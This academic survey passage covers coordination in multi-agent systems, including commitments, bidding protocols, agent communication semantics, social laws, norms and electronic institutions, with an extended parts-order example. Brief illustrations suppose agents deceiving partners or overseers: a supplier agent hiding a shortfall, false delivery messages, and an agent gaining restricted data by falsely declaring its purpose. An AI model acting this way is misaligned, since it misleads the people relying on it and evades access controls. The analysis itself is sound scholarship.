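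The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, but Jennings cites a proof that they cannot when messages may get lost or take an uncertain time to arrive, as can happen in real networks. If the supplier's agent sends a warning, it does not know whether the manufacturer has received it. An acknowledgement settles that, but then the manufacturer does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. A designer has to accept something weaker than mutual belief, for instance by treating one acknowledgement as sufficient and giving the commitment an expiry date.

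### Forming a team

A joint commitment needs a team, and the manufacturer's agent may have to find one. Wooldridge and Jennings (1999), in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, divide cooperation into four stages:

1. Recognition. An agent has a goal that it cannot achieve alone, or would rather not pursue alone, and believes that some particular group could achieve it. The manufacturer's agent cannot make parts, but knows of a supplier and a carrier that could together provide them.
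2. Team formation. The agent tries to win the group's support. If it succeeds, each member is committed to the goal for as long as the first agent still has it, but they have not yet decided what to do. If it fails, the group at least knows what the agent wanted.
3. Plan formation. The members negotiate a plan. Each makes its preferences known, and none has to accept another's proposal. The carrier's agent might object to a collection on Friday morning.
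4. Team action. The members form a joint intention to carry out the plan, and follow a convention that governs when they may stop and whom they must tell.

The model does not assume that agents are benevolent. They cooperate only if they choose to, so the process can break down at any stage.

The model also formalizes Jennings's distinction between commitments and conventions. A convention is a set of pairs, c = {(ρ₁, γ₁), …, (ρₗ, γₗ)}, each made up of a condition ρ and a goal γ. Whenever an agent believes the condition, it adopts the goal and keeps it until the commitment ends. For example, the condition could be "the order is impossible" and the goal "everyone in the team knows that the order is impossible". Wooldridge and Jennings show that three pairs of this kind reproduce a commitment much like that of Levesque and colleagues, and a designer could add a fourth to get an earlier warning.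 The model does not cover how agents agree on a convention.

### The Contract Net

In the 1999 model, an agent seeking help must already know which group could provide it, but the manufacturer's agent may not know who could supply the missing 400 parts. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, had designed a form of bidding that lets agents find suitable partners. His agents, which he calls nodes, were networked processors that worked together on problems.

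A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task and states who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. The manufacturer's agent could announce that it needs 400 parts, invite only firms that can meet its specification, ask for a price and delivery date, and set a deadline of noon on Thursday. Eligible nodes compare the announcement with others they have received and may bid. The manager awards the task to the most suitable bidder, which becomes the contractor. The contractor sends interim reports if the manager requests them and a final report with the results.

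When agents allocate tasks by bidding, both sides choose whom to work with. In Smith's simulation of a vehicle-tracking network, the managers could process signals but had no sensors, and each wanted a good spread of sensors around its area. The sensor nodes preferred the nearest manager because communication with it would be easiest. Bidding let each side apply its own criteria, with no central body to rank the matches.

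Smith made bids fully binding, so a node with several bids outstanding may win several tasks and have to queue them. Letting nodes refuse awards would prevent this, but would add at least one message to every transaction. He also found that a manager that gets no bids cannot tell why, so he let it ask for immediate replies, in which a node can report that it is busy, that it does not qualify, or that it ranks the task too low. The manager can then wait and try again if every node is busy, or relax its requirements if none qualifies.

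The protocol avoids the bottleneck that worries Jennings. Any node can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another, and a contractor can split its task and pass parts of it to others. No single failure can stop all the bidding. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again.

Jennings's terms fit this protocol well. A bid is a conditional commitment, the award removes the condition, the reports follow a social convention, and the manager's convention for a failed contract is to announce the task again. The protocol does not specify how a node with its own interests should decide what to bid. *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* fills this gap by having agents calculate a task's marginal cost, which is the amount it would add to the cost of their existing work. Each agent applies its own criteria, so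 competitive and cooperative agents can use the same protocol. A supplier's agent can then price an order sensibly, though the calculation does not ensure that the agent will report a shortfall.

### Whether the hypothesis could be false

The Contract Net fits Jennings's hypothesis so easily that the hypothesis may be broad enough to fit any method of coordination. Jennings supports it by taking three methods that were described without commitments or conventions and redescribing them in those terms. The first is organisational structure. An agent that takes on the role of diagnosing high-voltage faults in an electricity network makes a long-term commitment to that kind of work, and a decision to reorganise the agents follows a convention. The second is partial global planning, in which agents exchange outline plans and revise them as they learn more. The agents tell each other only about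 significant changes, to avoid setting off a chain of small revisions, and Jennings calls this an implicit convention. The third is multi-agent planning, in which a detailed plan commits every agent for a short time and a convention determines when to plan again.

The comparison is useful for showing how the methods differ in the length and detail of the commitments they create, but it is weaker as evidence for the hypothesis because the terms are so loosely defined. Jennings allows a convention to be empty, so an agent that never reconsiders anything still has one. A commitment can be private, and a convention need not be written down. In his 1993 paper, Jennings held that the ability to reason about others was not a matter of coordination as such, but the 1996 formula includes local reasoning, which could account for almost anything the other three terms leave out.

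A counterexample to the hypothesis would be a way for agents to take account of each other and act coherently without committing to anything. Two pedestrians approaching each other on a narrow pavement may manage this. Each watches the other, predicts their next step and adjusts, without settling on a route. One could reply that each step is a very brief commitment, but then every deliberate action would be a commitment, and the hypothesis would be no more informative than describing a light switch as a cooperative agent.

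Claims about particular conventions are easier to test. An experimenter could give two groups of agents the same tasks and machine failures, but require only one group to report dropped commitments. If reporting made no difference to missed deadlines or wasted journeys, that would count against the convention. Jennings called for evidence on how well different conventions work in different conditions. His model is more useful as a checklist for designers, who can ask what each agent in a system has committed to do, when it may withdraw and whom it must tell.

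### Traces in a shared environment

Ants find short routes to food without making commitments to one another. They leave a chemical trail, other ants follow and strengthen it, and trails that few ants use fade. Researchers call coordination through such traces stigmergy, and programmers have copied it in software.

Jennings can exclude the ants because he defines coordination as a process in which agents reason about each other's actions. Similar cases are harder to exclude when the agents do reason. Suppose the supplier's stock records are open to its business partners. On Wednesday the forecast for Friday falls from 1,000 parts to 600, and the carrier's agent reads the new forecast and books a smaller lorry. The supplier's agent has sent no message and may never have promised to keep anyone informed. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) argues that communication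 and agreement are not enough to model cooperation, and that even agents that plan and deliberate need forms of cooperation that emerge without either.

The arrangement works only if the forecast is accurate and up to date. A description in terms of commitments can include the supplier's commitment to the order and the carrier agent's convention of checking the forecast, but it leaves out the forecast itself. Researchers distinguish subjective coordination, which relies on the agents' own reasoning, from objective coordination, which puts the rules in something outside the agents, such as a shared database or message board. *Objective versus Subjective Coordination in the Engineering of Agent Systems* (Omicini and Ossowski, 2003) argues that any method for designing agent systems has to use both. Jennings's hypothesis is a good account of subjective coordination, but applying it to objective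 coordination as well directs attention to the agents when the fault may lie in the database.

### Willing partners

The hypothesis also explains little about why an agent would keep its commitments. In 1993, Jennings included among his open questions what could force agents to honour their commitments or stick to their conventions. The manufacturer cannot program the supplier's agent to keep its commitments, and that agent may gain by keeping quiet.

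Wooldridge and Jennings no longer assume that agents are benevolent, but they still assume that agents are truthful about their goals and preferences. They also don't specify why a group would want to help, saying that the reasons vary by application. Their model therefore describes how a willing supplier would cooperate, but it includes no incentive for an unwilling supplier to do so.

Levesque and colleagues argue that an agent in doubt about a joint goal should persist, because its partner will tell it if the goal becomes futile, and because the project would collapse if both gave up at the first suspicion. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties who each choose what is best for themselves end up with a result that neither wants. The comparison also exposes the argument's weakness, since each party in the dilemma does better by defecting whatever the other does,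 and defining their relationship as a joint commitment does not change those rewards. The argument works only for agents that already trust each other. Levesque and colleagues accept that if one party doubts the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other thinks there is. They observe that international treaties usually depend on verification for this reason.

*Commitments for MAS* criticises early research on multi-agent systems for a "mentalist bias", the habit of reducing commitments between agents to combinations of mutual beliefs and intentions. The manufacturer could hardly verify a commitment defined this way, because it consists of beliefs and goals inside the supplier's agent. If the parts fail to arrive, the manufacturer needs to show what the supplier owed it and when, and it can do so with a record of what the two agents agreed.

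## Public promises and messages that outsiders can check

A record of what two agents agreed helps the manufacturer only if everyone can tell what each message obliged its sender to do. Some researchers therefore look to agents' public statements, rather than their private intentions, as the basis for order among them. On this view, the supplier may build its agent however it likes, as long as the manufacturer, the carrier and an auditor all interpret the agent's messages the same way.

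### Speech acts

The idea that words can create obligations comes from the philosophy of language. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, drew attention to utterances that perform an action instead of describing one. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet. Austin called such utterances performatives and held that they are neither true nor false, although they can go wrong in other ways. An attempt to name a ship fails if the speaker was not appointed to name it, and a bet normally fails if nobody takes it.

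People who promise something without intending to do it are acting in bad faith, but they have still promised. Austin objected to the view that a promise describes an inner act of taking on a duty and doesn't exist without that act. He argued that this view would give an excuse to anyone who wanted to get out of a bet or a marriage.

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* classifies the things people do by speaking, largely by their purpose. A description is meant to represent how things are, whereas a promise obliges the speaker to do something. Searle illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" and later realises that the man bought pork chops, he can correct the mistake by changing the word, but a shopper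 who has bought the wrong thing can't correct his mistake by changing his wife's list.

Suppose that on Monday the supplier's agent sends two messages, one stating that the factory can make 1,000 parts this week and one promising to deliver them by Friday. On Wednesday it can correct the statement by changing the number to 600, but changing the number in the promise would not get the manufacturer the parts it was promised.

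### A message and its formal meaning

Researchers built these ideas into agent communication languages, in which each message has a label for the kind of act it performs as well as its content. One of the first was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, defined its messages by the "cognitive" states of the agents that use them. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, took a similar approach in its own standard. FIPA (2002) defines 22 kinds of act, including "inform", "request" and "agree". In its notation, the supplier's agent could accept the order like this:

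```
(agree
  :sender (agent-identifier :name supplier)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name manufacturer))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier)
              (deliver parts 1000 friday)) true)"
  :in-reply-to order1
  :protocol fipa-request
  :language fipa-sl)
```

The word "true" fills the place for conditions and means that there are none. The standard gives "agree" this formal meaning:

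⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, α)⟩, where α = Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ)

Precondition: Bᵢ α ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼ α ∨ Uifⱼ α)

Intended effect: Bⱼ α

Here i is the supplier's agent, j is the manufacturer's, *act* is the delivery and φ is the condition. I stands for intention and B for belief, so α is the statement that the supplier's agent intends to deliver. The precondition is that the sender must believe α and must not believe that the receiver already has a view about α, either firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe α.

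An agent that agrees to something in this language is therefore only reporting an intention, and Austin rejected that account of promising. The difference would matter on Wednesday, because FIPA treats an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which lapses once the supplier's agent concludes that it cannot make 1,000 parts. Under the formal meaning of its message, the agent then owes the manufacturer nothing. Austin called acts that commit the speaker to a course of action commissives, and Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, points out that neither the original KQML nor FIPA's language included any.

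### Whether anyone can check the meaning

FIPA requires an agent that uses one of its communicative acts to follow the act's formal definition. Wooldridge uses the term "semantic conformance testing" for determining whether a program respects a communication language's meanings whenever it sends a message. Checking the format of messages is trivial. To check an "inform" message, however, the tester would have to show that the program believes what it sends, and nobody knows how to identify beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind in an arbitrary program. In *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (2000) considers what would make a language verifiable, meaning that an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it.

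*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011) gives the example of an old program inside a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML or FIPA messages. The supplier's stock database might be such a program. It may contain the number 1,000, but nothing defines when the database believes that the factory can make 1,000 parts, so nobody can prove that its messages are sincere. The problem is manageable for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language with explicit beliefs and intentions, but the manufacturer can't realistically require every supplier to use it.

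Wooldridge's own solution was a small language whose meanings depend on the states of programs. In this language, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation where the agent's memory and position in the program are the same as they are now. The language has a commissive, *commit*ᵢ,ⱼ(α, φ), with which agent i guarantees to agent j that it will do α before φ becomes true. Agent i uses this message correctly only if it knows, in this sense, that it will do α in time.

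One can try to prove this from the programs, so the meaning is verifiable in principle. But the condition is very strict. If a machine might break down, the supplier's agent does not know that it will deliver by Friday, so it could not properly commit to doing so, even though businesses often make such promises. Proving it also requires the programs' code, which the supplier's customers are unlikely to see.

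A more radical solution is to stop defining messages by the sender's state of mind. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, argues that an agent's commitments to others can differ from its goals. An airline may sell 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane because it expects some passengers not to turn up. It is committed to every ticket holder but cannot have the goal of boarding all 120. If more than 100 arrive, it compensates those it leaves behind.

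FIPA's definitions fit commerce badly in other ways. FIPA assumes that agents are sincere and, in a footnote, sets aside cases where an agent might have reason not to be, such as protecting confidential information. An agent bargaining over a price will often have such a reason. Even an honest agent could not properly close a negotiation by informing its partner of the agreed price, because it would believe the partner already knew it.

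### Social commitments

Singh's alternative is the social commitment, an obligation that one agent publicly owes another. Jennings's commitments, by contrast, may be private. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write a social commitment as C(x, y, r, u). It means that x, the debtor, is committed to y, the creditor, that if the condition r holds, the result u will hold. A commitment can go through these changes:

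| Change | What causes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor makes the commitment | C(x, y, r, u) holds |
| Detach | The condition r comes true | The commitment becomes unconditional: C(x, y, ⊤, u), where ⊤ means "true" |
| Discharge | The result u comes true | The debtor has kept the commitment, and it ends |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The commitment ends |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The commitment ends |
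| Delegate | The debtor passes the commitment on | A new debtor z makes the same commitment: C(z, y, r, u) |
| Assign | The creditor passes the benefit on | The debtor makes the same commitment to a new creditor z: C(x, z, r, u) |

A debtor can discharge a commitment before it detaches, as when a seller delivers before the buyer pays. If a commitment detaches but the debtor fails to discharge it, the debtor is in breach.

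A commitment does not depend on what either agent believes. In one of Singh's examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to stop her from accepting another offer. Even if Alessia suspects this, the commitment still exists, and she can complain if Bianca does not supply the camera.

Statements can also create commitments. Singh distinguishes practical commitments, which are about what the debtor will do, from dialectical ones, in which the debtor commits to a claim being true. If the supplier's agent writes on Thursday that production is on schedule, the supplier has made a dialectical commitment. An auditor with access to the factory's records could check the claim without asking what the agent believed.

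Convention determines which commitment a message creates. A quoted share price only reports the last known trade, but a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. A quote to another business may stay open for 30 days, while an airline's quote to a traveller may stay open for a minute. The parties therefore have to agree on what their messages mean before they trade.

### The order as a public record

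Suppose the supplier's offer on Monday creates the commitment C(supplier, manufacturer, £5,000 paid, 1,000 parts delivered by 5 pm on Friday). The carrier later makes a separate commitment to the supplier.

| Time | Message or event | Supplier's commitment to the manufacturer | Carrier's commitment to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | The supplier's agent makes its offer | Created | None |
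| Monday, noon | The manufacturer's agent pays £5,000 and notifies the supplier's agent | Detached | None |
| Tuesday | The carrier's agent undertakes to deliver by 5 pm on Friday whatever the supplier loads by noon that day | Detached | Created |
| Wednesday | The factory's forecast falls to 600 parts, and the supplier's agent sends no message | Detached | Created |
| Friday, noon | The supplier loads 600 parts and notifies the carrier's agent | Detached | Detached |
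| Friday, 4 pm | The manufacturer's agent acknowledges 600 parts | Detached | Discharged |
| Friday, 5 pm | The deadline passes | Breached | Discharged |

An auditor can establish the breach from the messages, the payment and the receipt, without examining anyone's program. The same evidence clears the carrier, which delivered everything it received.

The record is less helpful for judging the silence of the supplier's agent on Wednesday. The agent had promised only parts, so it breached nothing by failing to warn the manufacturer. A duty to warn would need a second commitment, C(supplier, manufacturer, forecast below 1,000, warning within an hour). But only the supplier sees the forecast, so an auditor would need the factory's records to prove that the supplier had breached this commitment.

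On Wednesday, the supplier's agent could have asked the manufacturer to release it from the order in return for a new commitment to deliver 600 parts on Friday and 400 the following week. It could also have delegated the order to a competitor with enough stock. In Chopra and Singh's basic form of delegation, the original debtor remains committed too, so the manufacturer would still have had a claim on the supplier if the competitor failed. Cancelling would formally have ended the commitment, but a supplier that cancels after accepting payment fails Singh's simple test of compliance, which requires an agent to discharge every commitment that has detached.

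The record also depends on who has the authority to report each event. If the supplier's word were enough to establish delivery, the supplier could discharge its commitment with a false message. Requiring a receipt from the manufacturer prevents this, but a dishonest manufacturer might refuse to send one. The parties could instead agree to rely on the carrier's report, since the carrier has less reason to lie for either side.

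### When honest agents disagree about what they owe

The table treats the record as a single document, but in practice each agent often keeps its own, based on the messages it has sent and received. Chopra and Singh show that two agents' records can conflict even when both are honest and agree on what every message means.

Suppose the supplier's agent cancels its offer just as the manufacturer's agent pays, and the messages cross. Each agent acted before it saw the other's message, so each thinks the other acted too late. The manufacturer's agent thinks the supplier's commitment is now unconditional. The manufacturer expects 1,000 parts, and the supplier believes it owes none. A similar conflict arises if a buyer rejects an offer while the seller is sending it again. The seller sees the rejection last and thinks the offer is closed, while the buyer sees the repeated offer last and thinks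 it is open.

Chopra and Singh call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor infers that a commitment holds, the debtor infers it too. The reverse is unnecessary, because no harm comes of a debtor that thinks it owes something the creditor does not expect. One way to keep agents aligned would be to have them acknowledge messages before these take effect. But a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel a commitment, or even to discharge one, which Chopra and Singh consider incompatible with autonomy. Their solution lets agents send messages at any time and applies five principles:

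1. Novel creation: a message that creates a commitment has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. A commitment is stronger if it offers at least as much for no more in return, such as two books for the price of one.
2. Complete erasure: cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes all weaker ones, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
3. Accommodation: after a cancellation or release, agents treat the commitment as having held before, so an offer that arrives late has no effect.
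4. Notification: a creditor must tell the debtor when the condition has come true, and a debtor must tell the creditor when the result has.
5. Priority: the parties agree in advance whether a payment or a cancellation prevails if the two cross.

Under the first three principles, repeating the offer after the buyer has rejected it changes neither record. The agents need the priority rule for Monday's crossed messages. If payment takes priority, the supplier's agent must respond to the late payment by committing unconditionally to deliver. If cancellation takes priority, the manufacturer's agent must release the supplier when it sees the cancellation.

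Chopra and Singh prove that agents following these rules will be aligned. Alignment is easier to achieve than the mutual belief in Levesque and colleagues' theory of teams, because it does not require each agent to know what the other believes. The proof assumes that the network loses no messages and delivers messages between any two agents in order. It covers only moments when no messages are in transit and the agents have sent all required notifications. The rules do not prevent cheating. If payment prevails over cancellation, the manufacturer could read the cancellation, pay anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed.

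Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, identified a serious flaw in this solution. Two commitments between the same agents combine into a stronger one, so separate orders can interfere with each other. If cancellations have priority and the supplier cancels one order as the manufacturer pays for it, the manufacturer may have to release the supplier from every other order it has paid for, even if there are a million of them.

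In the revised version, each commitment belongs to a numbered transaction, and a cancellation or release ends all the commitments in that transaction but no others. It works even if messages arrive out of sequence, and it can establish that agents agree about one order while messages about another are still in transit. It also drops the priority rule. In effect, cancellation always prevails, so a manufacturer that has already paid would need a claim outside the transaction to get its money back.

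### Protocols for language-model agents

Developers have introduced new protocols for connecting language-model agents. Comparing these protocols with a social commitment shows how much an auditor could learn from them about the parts order.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. An application requests a list of a server's tools, calls one, and receives a result or an error. If the supplier ran such a server, the manufacturer's agent could place its order by calling a tool and might receive an order number. The protocol governs the format of the call and the reply, but any obligation comes from the contents of those messages and the supplier's terms of sale.

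Google announced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, in April 2025 and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation. In the versions published that year, an agent advertises its skills on a "card". It can respond to another agent's request by opening a task with an identifier and a status such as submitted, working, completed, failed or rejected. These statuses resemble the stages of a commitment, but they describe the progress of the work. If the supplier's agent marked the order as failed, the manufacturer would learn that work had stopped, but not whether the supplier still owed it parts or a refund. The supplier's agent also reports the status itself, so "completed" is the debtor's claim and doesn't show that the creditor received what it was owed.

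Signed payment mandates come closer to recording an obligation. In the Agent Payments Protocol, as Google published it in September 2025, a cart mandate lists the goods and the price. The merchant signs it, and then the buyer signs it to approve the purchase. This is close to C(merchant, buyer, payment, goods), and the signatures make it hard for either party to deny the terms later. An intent mandate instead records a user's instructions, such as a price limit, so that an agent can shop while the user is away. It documents what the user has authorised, which would matter if the agent overspent, but it does not oblige a merchant to supply anything.

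The mandates are mainly evidence that a payment was authorised. For the parts order, they could show that the supplier's commitment existed and that the manufacturer had met its condition by paying. An auditor would still need a delivery receipt to determine whether the supplier had discharged the commitment. The firms could provide this evidence by agreeing on a format for commitments and receipts and sending both as data through any of the three protocols.

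Even a complete record would not penalise the breach. In Singh's model, a commitment also has an organisational context, the body within which the debtor and creditor deal with each other. For a sale on eBay, that context is eBay, which might penalise a seller that fails to ship the goods. The manufacturer and the supplier would need a comparable body with authority over both.

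## Social laws, norms and institutions around the agents

A body with authority over both the manufacturer and the supplier could not only penalise broken promises but also set rules before any agent acts, and run the software through which the agents deal with each other. On this view, order should come mainly from the agents' surroundings. The designer of those surroundings doesn't need to know how an agent reasons or wait for it to promise anything.

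### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied restrictions that a designer fixes before the agents run. One of their examples was a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one person could program them all, and robots that had to negotiate every encounter might do little else. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two will meet head-on, so they won't need to negotiate.

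Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids the action a in any state where φ is true. The designer also chooses focal states, which agents may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law must therefore restrict agents enough to make one another's plans reliable, while leaving each agent enough freedom to have a plan.

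Suppose the supplier has two delivery robots and a single corridor, with the store at its west end and the loading dock at its east end. One robot can follow the other along the corridor, but they can't pass each other. Crossing takes a minute, and in each minute a robot at either end can cross or wait. The focal states are the two ends.

| Law | Can the robots collide? | Can each robot be sure of getting across? |
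|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Yes, if they set off from opposite ends in the same minute | No |
| Never enter the corridor | No | No |
| Do not go west while another robot is at the store | No | No, because a robot that parks at the store traps the other at the dock |
| Go east only in even minutes and west only in odd minutes | No | Yes, within two minutes |

Only the last law is useful. It consists of two pairs, (go east, the minute is odd) and (go west, the minute is even). Each robot can still decide when to cross and what to carry, although it may have to wait a minute beside an empty corridor.

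Shoham and Tennenholtz compared stricter and looser laws for robots on a grid of n × n points. Under the strictest, every robot follows the same winding route through the whole grid. This prevents collisions even if the robots can't sense each other, but a robot may have to visit nearly all n² points to reach a neighbouring one. A looser law sets up one-way streets with rules of priority at the junctions. It works only if robots can detect others one step away and the grid is large relative to the number of robots. A trip that would take a lone robot t steps then takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes at most about three times as long.

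### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. Thirty possible restrictions give more than a billion possible laws, and the restrictions interact. An action may have the desired effect only if the law forbids some other action, which a different plan may need.

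Finding a useful law can be hard, but a designer has to do it only once, before the agents start, and people can think of a rule like keeping right without any search. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identified easier cases. A computer can find a useful law quickly if an agent has few choices in each state, there are only a few focal states, and short plans with predictable steps connect them. The problem is also easier if an agent's state divides into separate components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

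van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007), in *Social laws in alternating time*, restated the problem in alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, a logic of what groups of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group G can make φ true whatever everyone else does. If robot A starts at the store and robot B at the dock, the purpose of the corridor law is

⟨⟨ ⟩⟩□¬crash ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇dock_A ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇store_B

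The first part has an empty group, so it means that the robots never crash, whatever they do within the law. The other two parts mean that A can ensure that it eventually reaches the dock, and B that it eventually reaches the store.

This notation separates the questions of whether a given law achieves its purpose, whether any law could, and how to construct one. Existing programs for checking ATL formulas can answer the first question efficiently. The second is still NP-complete despite the added generality.

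The designer can also give a law a purpose beyond letting each agent reach its own goals. In a market, that purpose might be ¬⟨⟨supplier, carrier⟩⟩◇(paid ∧ ¬delivered), which means that the supplier and the carrier can't guarantee themselves payment without delivery, even by working together. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, also allow such formulas in the conditions of the law itself. The law could then forbid a robot to take the last pallet if that would leave another robot with no way to fill its order. Finding a law remains NP-complete with these conditions.

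### Laws with as few restrictions as possible

A useful law may forbid more than it needs to. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for useful laws with the fewest constraints. These laws give an agent the most room to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change.

*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of three factories, a, b and c, that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. A strict law gives each factory its own day. A looser law bans a from dumping on day 1, b on day 2 and c on day 3, which still ensures that at most two dump on any day. This looser law is minimal because the fish could die if the government dropped any of the three bans.

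This comparison leaves out that the fish survive if one factory breaks the stricter law, because at most two factories then dump on the same day. Under the looser law, a single violation can kill the fish. A designer who expects some disobedience may therefore prefer a few restrictions that would be unnecessary if everyone complied.

Shi and Naumov also consider laws that always leave someone responsible for a disaster, even if they don't prevent it. Suppose the only rule is that a must not dump on day 1. If all three factories dump that day, a has broken the law. If they all dump on day 2 or 3, nobody has broken it, but b and c are both responsible, because either could have saved the fish by dumping on day 1. With no law, no factory could have been sure of preventing the disaster by itself, so none would be responsible in this sense. Under the single rule, the factories are free to negotiate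 a schedule, and an investigator still knows whom to blame if they fail. Finding the smallest law of either type is NP-hard, but efficient methods can find an approximation.

All this work assumes that agents obey the laws or, in Shi and Naumov's case, that someone can identify those that don't. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents, and Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. For example, a carrier's robot that is late for its next job might well enter the corridor during a minute when it isn't allowed to.

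### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A social law of this kind only forbids, while norms can also oblige and permit. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues define a normative system as one whose behaviour depends partly on norms and which cannot be properly described without them.

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of norms for language-model agents that write software. A prohibition bars an agent from submitting code that leaks private data. An obligation requires it to scan the code for security flaws before submitting it. A permission allows the team's lead agent to create a new branch, which is a separate line of development. Each norm specifies the two agents concerned, the condition that triggers it and the result it calls for.

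A norm for the parts order might require any supplier to warn its customer within an hour if its forecast falls below the quantity ordered. This has the same content as the extra commitment the manufacturer needed to get a warning on Wednesday. But a commitment binds the supplier because its agent made it, whereas a norm binds every supplier that joins the market, including those that would never have offered to give warnings.

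Institutions also need constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, describes a shared knowledge base in which an entry counts as validated once it has passed review. A market could similarly count parts as delivered when the manufacturer signs for them. Without such a rule, the obligation to deliver would be hard to apply, because the firms could disagree about whether the parts had been delivered.

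### Preventing violations or punishing them

An institution can make a forbidden action impossible, which is called regimentation, or leave it possible and respond afterwards. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) compares the two using chess. A computer chess program can block a diagonal rook move. In a live tournament a player can make that move, and a referee has to notice it and order the player to take it back.

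Regimentation guarantees compliance, but it can slow ordinary business. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every recipient open the parcel and approve the contents while the courier waits. Regimentation also blocks violations that would do some good. If the software let the carrier's lorry leave only with 1,000 parts on board, the 600 finished parts would stay in the warehouse.

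The software must also be able to recognise the forbidden action. Johnson's knowledge base notifies agents of new entries, except where the contributor's conditions don't allow the agent's use of the material. In a test with 1,000 entries, matching by subject alone produced 158 notices, of which 78 broke a contributor's conditions. Checking the conditions as well blocked those 78 and let through the other 80. But the check relies on what agents declare about themselves, so a drug company's marketing agent could receive research closed to marketers by declaring a scientific purpose.

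Enforcing a norm through punishment requires further norms, which Grossi and colleagues illustrate with rules for allocating organs to transplant patients. The main norm forbids the use of racial data. A check norm requires inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a hospital that breaks the rule to pay a fine. Someone must pay for the inspections, some violations will go unnoticed, and a fine doesn't undo the harm. The threat of a fine also fails to deter an agent that expects to gain more from the violation than it would lose by paying. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where much of what agents do is hidden from the monitor.

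The inspectors may also fail to do their job. Grossi and colleagues express this problem in a formula:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

To implement a set of norms, an institution regiments some of them, making violations impossible, and adds check norms and reaction norms for the rest, which require someone to detect violations and respond to them. The added norms must then be implemented too. For example, a chess tournament may have a committee to correct the referee, but the committee can also make mistakes. The chain ends only when the institution regiments the last set of norms or leaves violations of it unpunished.

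Grossi and colleagues argue that software institutions need only one level of enforcement, because the designer programs the enforcers and can rely on them to follow the rules. They admit in a footnote that this would change if institutions delegated enforcement to outside agents. The argument is also doubtful if the enforcer is a language model that judges whether messages break a rule, because the designer can't guarantee its verdicts. A market that used such a model would need a second level of enforcement, such as a right of appeal to a person.

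### An electronic institution at work

An electronic institution is software that stands between agents and admits only permitted messages and moves. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, built a general version that can run any institution that a designer has specified in the right format. The agents can come from different owners and use any programming language, as long as they can open a channel to the institution. It works like this:

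1. The designer lists the roles that agents can play, such as buyer and seller, and divides the business into scenes. A scene is a conversation with a fixed set of stages, and the specification states which role can send which message at each stage, and when time runs out.
2. An agent asks to enter. If an institution manager admits it, the agent gets a governor, a program through which all its messages must pass.
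3. When the agent wants to send a message, the governor forwards it to the manager of the scene. The scene manager checks it against the specification and what has happened so far.
4. If the message is valid, the scene manager moves the scene to its next stage and passes the message to the recipients' governors. If not, nobody receives it, and the sender's governor tells the sender that the action failed.
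5. An agent that wants to go to another scene asks its governor, and a transition manager checks whether its role allows this.
6. The governor keeps a list of the agent's obligations. In an auction, accepting an offer could add an obligation to pay, which the governor removes once the agent has paid.

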